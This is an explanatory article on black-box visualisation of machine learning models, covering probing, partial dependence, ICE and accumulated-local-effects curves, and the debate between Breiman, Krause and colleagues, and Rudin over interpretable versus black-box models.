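# Black-box visualisation of machine learning models: understanding a model from its inputs and outputs

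## Three ways to observe a model from its inputs and outputs

Black-box visualisation is a way of studying a machine learning model through its inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. Someone supplies inputs, collects the outputs and displays the relationship as a curve, a chart or a set of sliders with a live result. Engineers call any device they study from the outside a "black box". The approach suits models that are too large for anyone to read or that their owners keep secret.

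A trained model can be treated as a function that takes a list of values describing one case and returns a number. For example, a hospital might use a model that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from four values: age, blood glucose, body mass index and whether the patient takes blood-pressure tablets. Each of these input variables is a *feature*. One patient's full set of values, which is one row in the hospital's table, is an *item*. Given an item, the model returns a *prediction score*, such as 0.34, which the hospital reads as a 34% chance of diabetes within two years. In the earlier training stage, an algorithm adjusts the function until its scores fit the known outcomes of past patients.

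### Why some models are hard to read

People can understand some models by reading them directly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see the weight on glucose. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is glucose above 125? is the patient over 60?) with a prediction at the end of each path. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the small set that researchers generally accept as understandable.

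A random forest consists of many decision trees, perhaps a hundred, and its answer is their majority vote. At every branching of a tree, the algorithm that grows it may choose only among a few randomly picked features. Anyone can still read any one tree, but a patient's result now depends on a hundred paths, and no single question determines it. In a neural network, the glucose value passes through many layers of weighted sums, which mix it with every other feature. There may be thousands of weights or vastly more, and none of them is "the weight on glucose".

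A model can be opaque because it is large or because it is secret. Guidotti and colleagues define black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime and which its maker treats as a proprietary secret.

### The 2016 framework

In the short workshop paper *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) describe the approach in general terms. They acknowledge that many uses of machine learning need no interpretation, because a team can test a chess program or a face recogniser and put it to use based on its results alone. Interpretation also takes people's time, and people make mistakes at it, but they see three situations in which it is worth doing.

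One is discovery, where the model summarises complicated data and the user wants to learn about the world from it. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes an example from the late 1970s. He grew a large decision tree from Colorado court records to find out what delayed criminal trials, and explained it to the state's judges. One split isolated District N because of its long delays, and as he was leaving he heard one judge tell another that this confirmed an old suspicion about the people there.

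The next situation concerns trust and accountability. When a model helps to decide something important about a person, others need some understanding of what it does and why. The last is diagnosis and comparison, where developers want to know where a model goes wrong or how two models differ. Accuracy figures can fail to show this. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files and a classifier of wolves and dogs that relied on snow in the background. Neither flaw lowered the model's performance on the test data.

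Krause and colleagues then separate a model's *structure* from its *representation*. The structure is what training produced, such as the splits of a tree or the weights of a network. A representation is whatever someone uses to convey the model to a person, and it need not show the structure. For example, a plot of risk against glucose represents the hospital's model without showing any of its trees. They conclude that neither the training method nor the internal form alone determines how interpretable a model is. A model made of a thousand rules is hard to read, even though rules are supposedly easy to read, and by 2016 researchers had found ways to visualise some of what happens inside neural networks.

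Two kinds of visualisation follow from this. *White-box* visualisation shows a model's structure, as in a diagram of a decision tree, while *black-box* visualisation shows only the relation between input and output. Krause and colleagues judged that black-box visualisation had received less attention, and they divided it into three modes according to what the user relates to the outcome. The hospital's model can illustrate each mode, with invented numbers.

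**Items to outcome.** The user *probes* the model by entering chosen items and observing the result. For example, a doctor enters a patient aged 58 with a glucose of 118 mg/dL, a body mass index of 31 and no tablets, and the model predicts a risk of 0.34. When the doctor lowers only the glucose, to 95 mg/dL, the predicted risk falls to 0.21. The same change may have a different effect for another patient.

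**Single feature to outcome.** The user follows one feature across its whole range. A plot of the score against glucose, for example, might stay flat up to 100, climb steeply until 140 and then level off. Most methods for drawing such a line average over many patients, which can hide differences between them. If high glucose raises the score sharply for patients on tablets and hardly at all for the rest, the line shows a moderate rise that matches neither group. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

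**Multiple features to outcome.** The user looks at many features together, for example by taking all the patients with high scores and grouping those with similar feature values. One group might be people over 65 with high glucose, and another might be people in their forties with a high body mass index who take tablets. The two groups score high for different reasons, and a glucose curve would not separate them.

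Krause and colleagues had built a tool for each of the last two modes. Prospector lets users follow and edit single features, and Class Signatures lets them compare groups of patients across many features. Prospector also supports probing, since users can change a patient's values and see how the score changes, so the modes overlap in practice.

### Where the inputs come from

All three modes need inputs for the model. Krause and colleagues write that these can come from training data, held-out data, simulated data or a combination of them.

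Training data are the items the algorithm used to fit the function. They are plentiful, but they understate the model's errors because the algorithm has already adjusted the model to those patients. Held-out data, also called test data, come from past patients whom the developers kept out of training. Their outcomes are also known, so the user can compare the model's score for each patient with what happened.

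Simulated data are items that the user makes up. The 58-year-old with the lowered glucose is one, since the hospital may have no such patient on file. Krause and colleagues remark that simulated data are much less common in machine learning than the other two kinds, but call them a promising direction for probing. Two real patients who differ in glucose will usually differ in age, weight and medication too, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of glucose. With simulated data, a doctor can change a patient's glucose and keep everything else the same. A doctor can also test the model on a rare kind of patient before the hospital sees one.

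Hand-made items have two drawbacks. A made-up patient has no true outcome, so probing with one shows what the model does but not whether it is right. It is also easy to make up a patient who could hardly exist, such as a nine-year-old on blood-pressure tablets with the body mass index of a heavy adult. The model scores this patient like any other, even though its training data contains nothing relevant. This is called *extrapolation*, and it also affects some methods for drawing single-feature curves, which create such patients by the thousand.

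### Breiman's claim and the reply

The framework challenges a claim by Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley who had developed random forests, that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". As evidence, he compared single trees with forests on ten data sets. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the single tree erred on 12.4% of test cases and the forest on 3.4%. On breast cancer data, the error rates were 5.9% and 2.9%. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called the conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better.

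Krause and colleagues say that they cannot definitely refute this, but that it "may actually be a false dichotomy". If people can interpret a model from its inputs and outputs, however it works inside, then the hospital can keep its accurate forest and still understand it. Krause and colleagues accept that the best predictors may be complicated, but not that this must make them harder to understand. Their argument depends on the displays being faithful to the model and people reading them correctly.

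Breiman had already gone some way towards the same answer, though the 2016 paper does not mention this. He wrote later in his article that the dilemma "can be resolved", because the goal of an analysis is accurate information and a model need not be simple to provide it. His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables, to predict who died. Logistic regression, a standard readable model, erred on 17.4% of cases, and its coefficients pointed to variables 7 and 11. Predicting from those two alone gave an error of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from calling everyone a survivor. A random forest erred on 12.3%. To find out what it relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and counted how many more predictions went wrong. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. He also plotted both against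 the predicted probability of death. This is close to black-box inspection in the 2016 sense, although Breiman ran the shuffling tree by tree inside the forest. In this one small data set, the readable model gave worse information than the forest.

The opposite objection to Breiman is that accurate models often need not be complicated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues this for *noisy* problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with illness or repeat offending. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. It also leaves a great many models about equally good, and some of these are likely to be simple. Rudin adds that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow, because it included linear models and the unoptimised trees of the 1980s but not generalised additive models,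 which give each feature its own curve and add the curves up. Some of Breiman's own figures fit the argument. On diabetes records, the forest and the single tree had similar error rates, 24.2% and 25.3%. The halved error on breast cancer fits less well. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate for images and language, which are not noisy in this sense.

Later comparisons on tabular data give mixed results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty data sets, using 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. In *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark that gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, scored 1292 with tuning and ensembling. The best neural network scored 1569, and CatBoost,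 a large ensemble of trees, scored 1432 without tuning.

The leaders have since changed, with Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 in front in the November 2026 ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026). The TabPFN models are neural networks that take the labelled table itself as part of their input. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) note that the many layers in such networks make it hard to trace a prediction back to the features. Their readable alternative, a separate linear rule for each patient, trails one such network by 1.1 percentage points over 386 evaluations. It still depends on that network, which is used to produce the predictions the rule is fitted to and to choose similar past patients.

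So on tabular data a readable model often predicts almost as well, and the hospital might do well to try one first. Krause and colleagues' proposal is still needed where a readable model predicts noticeably worse, or where somebody else built the model and will not open it. In 2016 they offered their two tools only as "initial anecdotal evidence" that users need not accept worse predictions to gain interpretability, and said that user studies were still to be done.

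Researchers have since studied these tools in several ways. Some have worked out mathematically what a given curve calculates and when it misleads, and case reports describe people using the tools on real models. Others have run experiments and interviews with users, or planted a known flaw in a model to see which method finds it. The most recent work compares what investigators learn about large language models with and without access to the models' internals.

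## Why these methods work with any model, and what follows from that

When the doctor lowers the glucose value entered for a patient and the predicted risk falls from 0.34 to 0.21, the comparison uses only those two predictions. The result would be the same if the hospital replaced its random forest with a neural network that gave the same two scores. Every black-box method relies only on a model's predictions, so it can be applied to any model, but this also limits what people can learn from it.

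### The argument from the definition

A black-box method submits an item x to a model f, receives the score f(x), perhaps uses that score to choose the next item, and finally draws a picture from the items and scores. If a second model g returns the same score as f for every possible item, the method draws the same picture for both models, as long as any random choices are the same in both runs. It starts with the same item for both and gets the same score. Its next item can depend only on the items and scores so far, so that item is the same too, and so on until the last query. This holds whether f is a forest, a neural network or a points system that a committee wrote by hand.

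*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) defines *model-agnostic* methods as those with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, whereas *model-specific* methods use its internal structure.

Two small trees illustrate the difference. One tests whether glucose is above 125 and then whether the patient takes tablets, and it predicts high risk only if both are true. The other makes the same tests in the opposite order. They make the same prediction for every patient, but one diagram has glucose at the top and the other has tablets. Someone who assumes the top test is the most important will draw different conclusions from the two diagrams, whereas probing gives the same result for both trees.

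Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this property a requirement for *attribution* methods, which divide the credit for one prediction among the features, relative to a neutral baseline item. Their requirement, *implementation invariance*, is that a method must give identical attributions for any two *functionally equivalent* networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) writes this as f = g implies φᵢ(x; f) = φᵢ(x; g) for every feature i and item x, where φᵢ is the credit given to feature i. A network often has more weights than it needs, so training from different starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it undesirable for the credit to depend on these differences.

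Some methods designed for neural networks fail the requirement that an explanation depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the score backwards through the layers, using finite steps in place of derivatives. The chain rule makes intermediate layers cancel out of a derivative, but it does not hold in general for finite steps, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations.

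Black-box methods automatically satisfy implementation invariance, but some invariant methods are not black-box. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, is invariant but needs a model with informative derivatives, because it adds up the derivatives of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the item. A forest's score is flat except where it jumps, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the sum is zero.

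### The practical case for separating model and explanation

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe five advantages of model-agnostic methods over using only readable models. They presented the paper at the same workshop where Krause and colleagues described their framework.

Developers can choose the most accurate model, a benefit that Krause and colleagues also stressed. Ribeiro and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. Even ignoring negation, the vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules or a small tree to be accurate.

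Black-box methods also leave open the form of the explanation and its level of detail, whereas a readable model largely fixes both in advance. Some users want the evidence for a prediction, someone debugging a model may want the evidence against the prediction, and others want to know what would change the result. People also differ in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

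The explanation can use features other than those the model uses. Many text models receive each word as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually. An investigator can delete words from a sentence, record how the score changes and explain the result in terms of those words. For an image, the investigator can hide patches instead of changing single pixels.

Switching models then takes little effort. If the hospital moves from a forest to a neural network, its doctors can keep the glucose plot they already know how to read. If they had relied on a decision tree, they would have to learn a new kind of display or keep using the tree after better models appeared.

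Finally, a team can compare rival models on the same display. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with their method, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of one item, collects the model's scores for them and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a *surrogate*, a simpler model that approximates those scores. It chooses the surrogate g from a family G to minimise L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the model f near the item x, Πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

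In one example, LIME explained the predictions of two classifiers for the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was a neural network using sentence embeddings. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights, so a reader could compare them directly. The network's chart gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together made the sentence positive. A sum of separate word weights cannot express an interaction, so the shared format hid part of how the network responded.

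Comparing models is also useful in science. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) recommends fitting many families of model to the same data and checking whether their interpretations agree, which is easier when the interpretations all have the same form.

Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a very complex model may be hard to understand as a whole, and that explanations of single predictions may seem inconsistent because a flexible model can use a feature differently from case to case. For text, they had shown users a small set of representative explanations, but they did not know how to extend this to images or tables. They also noted that some legal or ethical settings may demand exact explanations and rule out a black box altogether. A readable model is preferable if it is just as accurate, or if interpretability matters much more than accuracy. It is also easier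 to correct, because users' feedback can be applied directly to its parts. Carrillo and colleagues add that model-agnostic methods can be slow on complex models and that their results vary with the sample of items.

### What queries leave undetermined

Because black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, they cannot show that two models work differently if the models give the same output for every input.

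*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that add numbers on an 11-hour clock face, where the total starts again from zero when it reaches 11. One system stores a table with a separate answer for each of the 121 possible sums, while the other applies a single rule to all of them. Their answers match exactly, but changing one stored answer leaves the other 120 unchanged, whereas changing the rule affects many sums at once. Lžičař counts 1,210 independent ways to change the table's predictions and 10 ways to change the rule's.

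Collecting more data of the same kind does not get round this. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs follow identical probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. They proved that no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

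He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. For the hospital, such differences would matter mainly when developers edit or retrain the model, because until then only its predictions affect patients.

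However, nobody knows all of those predictions. A model with 25 yes/no features has 2²⁵ (33,554,432) possible inputs. At 1,000 predictions a second, trying them all would take over nine hours, and each further yes/no feature would double the time. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features. Even if all 46 were yes/no features, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients, and trying them all at the same speed would take more than 2,000 years.

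Suppose two models with 25 yes/no features differ on exactly one input. Ten thousand different queries chosen at random have about a 0.03% chance of including it. Investigators therefore have to assume that a model behaves between the tested points much as it does at them. This assumption may be reasonable for an ordinary model, but queries alone cannot guarantee that it holds. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will find.

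Black-box methods also require features that people understand. A plot of risk against an unnamed mixture of forty laboratory values would be accurate but useless to a doctor. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can use different features from the model's, but this helps only where somebody can translate the inputs into familiar terms, such as embeddings into words.

Even a familiar feature name can mislead. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A curve of risk against heart rate would make little sense to anyone who did not know this.

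### Model-agnostic does not mean free of assumptions

A method can accept any model and still depend on choices that its designers or users made. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two features. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the item (1, 3), and the question is which feature deserves credit for the increase.

Integrated gradients moves both features along a straight line from the baseline to the item. Along that line x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley approach, which comes from game theory, changes one feature at a time and averages over the possible orders. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets it, so on average each feature gets half. The methods disagree even though both satisfy implementation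 invariance and the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

LIME requires similar decisions about how to alter the item, what counts as near it and how simple the surrogate should be. Probing appears to assume the least, but the user still decides which feature to change and what to hold fixed. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that these methods will run on any model and any data, but the interpretation can be unreliable. Related features are one cause, since changing one of them alone can make the model extrapolate beyond its training data.

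### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand directly for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, and says that it "must be wrong", because if it matched perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has reason to distrust both models.

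A close match is not enough either, because the two models may rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

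This argument applies most directly to surrogates. When a doctor probes the hospital's model, the score on the screen is the model's own prediction, so it cannot be unfaithful to the model. Probing could also avoid the error that Rudin attributes to ProPublica. An investigator who could query a model and change only a person's recorded race would see whether the score moved. A single-feature curve also summarises real predictions, so Rudin's proposed name fits it. The curve can still leave out a great deal, so her complaint that explanations omit too much also applies.

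She also has practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, an omission a judge could see at once in a readable model. She reports that a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

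Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy.

### The asthma example

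Caruana and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.

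A less accurate system with readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma feature, but they did not know what other similar patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

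Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's data sets. Its 56 terms were a curve for each feature and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. The asthma pattern had its own graph, which an expert could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, patterns the original project had not noticed.

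Black-box inspection would probably have found the asthma pattern in the neural network. Someone could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in every record and seen the average score fall. The additive model's 56 graphs are the entire model, so a reviewer who checks them all misses no term, but a network can combine features in ways that no set of single-feature curves can show.

In both cases the reviewer needs medical knowledge to see that anything is wrong. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer that wants to predict what will happen to patients under existing care. It needs correcting only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

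### Replies to Rudin

Much of the dispute depends on whether an equally accurate readable model exists. The comparisons on tabular data described earlier were mixed, but a more specialised one supports Rudin's position. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine, the additive model mentioned earlier, with several black boxes. In the main comparison, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine also processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while one large neural network took over 19 minutes.

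Evidence also supports her concession about effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets and finds that those designed to keep a model as small as possible take significantly longer to train.

Philosophers have questioned the assumption that inexact explanations are useless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that science has never required strict fidelity. Physicists learn from models with frictionless surfaces, and an explanation of a black box may simplify in the same way. The task is then to distinguish useful simplifications from deceptive ones.

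Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare post-hoc explanations with those of human experts, who often cannot report how they actually reached a judgement. They argue that post-hoc explanations can give doctors a *functional* understanding, meaning that they can predict how the output will respond to a change in the input. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. They also report contrary evidence, including a study in which empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to genuine ones.

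These replies answer the claim that an inexact explanation cannot help anyone, but they do not show that a particular display does help. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts this and calls for systematic validation. The understanding that black-box displays can offer is functional, and researchers can test for it by asking users to predict the model's response to an input they have not yet tried. Rudin's weaker proposal is compatible with all of this, since a hospital that has to report the accuracy of a readable alternative can see how much accuracy it would give up by using it.

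## Single-feature curves: what they calculate and when they mislead

Probing shows a doctor how one patient's predicted risk changes at a lower glucose level. To see how the hospital's model uses glucose across all its patients, the doctor needs a curve of predicted risk against glucose. There are several ways to calculate this curve, and the results can differ considerably for the same model and patients because each method handles the patients' other features differently.

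### Partial dependence

The most common method is *partial dependence*, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. According to *VINE* (2019), a paper about displaying interactions in black-box models, these plots have become standard in open-source and proprietary toolkits.

To find the height of the glucose curve at 140, a program sets every patient's glucose to 140 in the hospital's table. It leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on each altered row and averages the scores. It repeats this for each of the other glucose values on a chosen grid and joins the averages into a curve.

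In symbols, let cᵢ stand for everything in patient i's record except glucose, and let f(v, cᵢ) be the model's score for that record with v as the glucose value. For n patients,

PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)].

For three invented patients and three glucose values, the calculation looks like this:

| Patient | Glucose 95 | Glucose 118 | Glucose 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 58, no tablets | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
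| Aged 72, tablets | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Aged 35, no tablets | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

With 10 glucose values and 2,000 patients, the program needs 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 predictions. A heat map of two features on a 10-by-10 grid needs 200,000. *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis* (Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways of choosing the grid: every value that occurs in the training data, evenly spaced values, or percentiles. A coarse grid saves time but can miss changes between its points. If the score jumps at a glucose of 125 and drops back at 130, a grid with neighbouring points at 120 and 135 will show neither change.

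Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticise the method in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, but they grant that it needs little computation, works with any learning algorithm, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain. It is also statistically stable because it relies on averages.

When a model is additive, meaning a sum of single-feature curves, partial dependence recovers the exact shape of each curve. Overwriting glucose, for example, changes only the glucose term, while the other terms add the same constant at every point. Apley and Zhu (2016) call this property additive recovery in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Partial dependence can mislead when features interact, or when they are closely related and the model is flexible.

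### One line for each item

Each patient's row in the table is a small curve in its own right. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing all of these lines instead of only their average. They named them *individual conditional expectation* curves, or ICE curves:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ).

Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves, so drawing the individual curves as well takes no extra predictions. The Python library scikit-learn can draw the average on top of the individual curves, as its guide to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* illustrates with bicycle-hire data.

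Averaging can hide a feature's effect. Suppose x takes values evenly between −1 and 1, and z is 0 or 1, equally often and independently of x. The model returns x when z is 1 and −x when z is 0. To calculate partial dependence at x = 0.5, the program sets x to 0.5 in every row. The model then returns 0.5 for half the rows and −0.5 for the other half, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at any other value v, because ½ × v + ½ × (−v) = 0.

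The partial dependence curve is therefore a flat line at zero, and a model that did not use x would also produce a flat curve. Yet the prediction for every item depends on x. The ICE curves show this dependence because they form two straight lines, with a slope of +1 where z is 1 and −1 where z is 0.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same effect in boosted trees trained on 1,000 simulated items. The outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one feature when a second feature was positive, and fell by 5 when it was negative. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat, while some ICE curves rose and others fell. Goldstein and colleagues report that Friedman himself regarded the average as a useful summary only where a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the others.

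Goldstein and colleagues also tried the method on a random forest trained on real data to predict house prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the average age of the homes was almost flat, perhaps falling slightly. Some ICE curves rose, but they started at such different heights that their slopes were hard to compare. They therefore subtracted each curve's value at the lowest age, so that all the curves began at zero. These *centred* ICE curves fanned out, differing by up to about 14% of the range of prices.

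They then coloured the lines by home size. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. A plot of the slopes showed that they were all close to zero below an age of about 60 and diverged above it.

ICE curves can also reveal that a feature has no interactions, in which case the lines all have the same shape and differ only in height. A partial dependence curve cannot show this, because the average can look the same whether or not the lines are parallel.

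With thousands of patients, the lines overlap too much to tell apart, so Hooker and Mentch suggest plotting a random sample of them. A sample can miss a small group of patients for whom the model behaves differently. ICE curves also use the same overwritten rows as partial dependence, and some of those rows describe people who could not exist.

### Accumulated local effects

Hooker and Mentch illustrate the problem with a model whose features include gender and pregnancy. If a program assigns pregnancy values without regard to gender, it tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

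One remedy is to average the scores of only those real patients whose glucose is close to 140, but Apley and Zhu advise against the resulting curve, which they call a *marginal plot*. Patients with high glucose also tend to be older and heavier, so the curve also includes the effects of age and weight. It could rise steeply even if the model did not use glucose.

Their own method, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), also compares patients only near their real values, but it averages changes in the score instead of the scores themselves. For glucose, it works as follows:

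1. Cut the range of glucose into intervals that contain about equal numbers of patients.
2. Take each patient in an interval and get two scores from the model, one with glucose at the interval's upper edge and one with glucose at its lower edge. Keep everything else in the record unchanged, and subtract the lower-edge score from the upper-edge score.
3. Average these differences over the patients in the interval. This average is the *local effect*.
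4. Add up the local effects from left to right. The height of the curve at a glucose of v is the total up to the interval that contains v.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over all the patients.

If zₖ is the upper edge of interval k, the uncentred curve is

ALE(v) is the sum, over all intervals k up to the one containing v, of the average of [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] over the patients i in interval k.

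Both scores in a pair belong to the same patient, with the same age and weight, so a difference between older and younger patients cannot be mistaken for an effect of glucose.

ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. Each patient falls in one interval and requires two predictions, so 2,000 patients require 4,000 predictions however many intervals there are. On a laptop, with 17,393 items and 100 intervals, Apley and Zhu computed an ALE curve in less than a second and a partial dependence curve in about five seconds. A plot of two features together took less than a second with ALE and about eight minutes with partial dependence.

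### Four numbers for the same feature

Another example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ always equals x₁, and the model returns x₁ × x₂.

For partial dependence at v, the program sets x₁ to v in every row and leaves x₂ unchanged. The average of x₂ is ½, so the curve is v/2. For ALE, a small increase in x₁ raises the score by x₂ times that increase, and the real items near x₁ = z have x₂ = z. Adding up these effects from 0 to v gives v²/2 before centring. A marginal plot averages the scores of real items at v, which gives v².

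Suppose the model now adds 10 to its prediction whenever x₁ is above 0.8 and x₂ is below 0.2. No real item fits that description, so no real prediction changes. But the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.9 rises by 2. To calculate it, the program sets x₁ to 0.9 in every row and averages the predictions, and the fifth of the rows with x₂ below 0.2 each gain 10.

| Curve for x₁ | Formula | Height at 0.9 | Height at 0.9 after the change |
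|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal plot | v² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Partial dependence | v/2 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| ALE, uncentred | v²/2 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The new height of 2.45 is more than twice the highest score that any real item can get. The ALE curve does not change because the method moves x₁ only as far as the edges of the interval that contains its real value. It would reach the altered corner only with an interval wider than 0.6. The two versions of the model give every real item the same score, so a model's builder can produce a misleading curve without changing how the model treats real people.

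Ordinary training can also produce this kind of error unintentionally. Apley and Zhu generated 200 items in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at low values, because it averaged in the tree's scores for items with a low x₁ and a high x₂. The data contained no such items, and the tree's scores for them were much too large. The ALE curves came close to the true effects of both features.

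They then added noise to the outcome and repeated the test with small neural networks, training a new one on each of 50 simulated data sets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. All 50 pairs of ALE curves were close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out these errors, because held-out items come from the same region as the training data and never test the model in the empty corners.

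The laptop timings come from a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 11 features. The two methods gave different curves for the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. The ALE curve rose until about 26 °C and then declined, while the partial dependence curve kept rising, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu trust the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, since nobody knows the true curve. But feeling temperature is closely tied to actual temperature, so partial dependence had to combine feeling temperatures of 40 °C with cold days.

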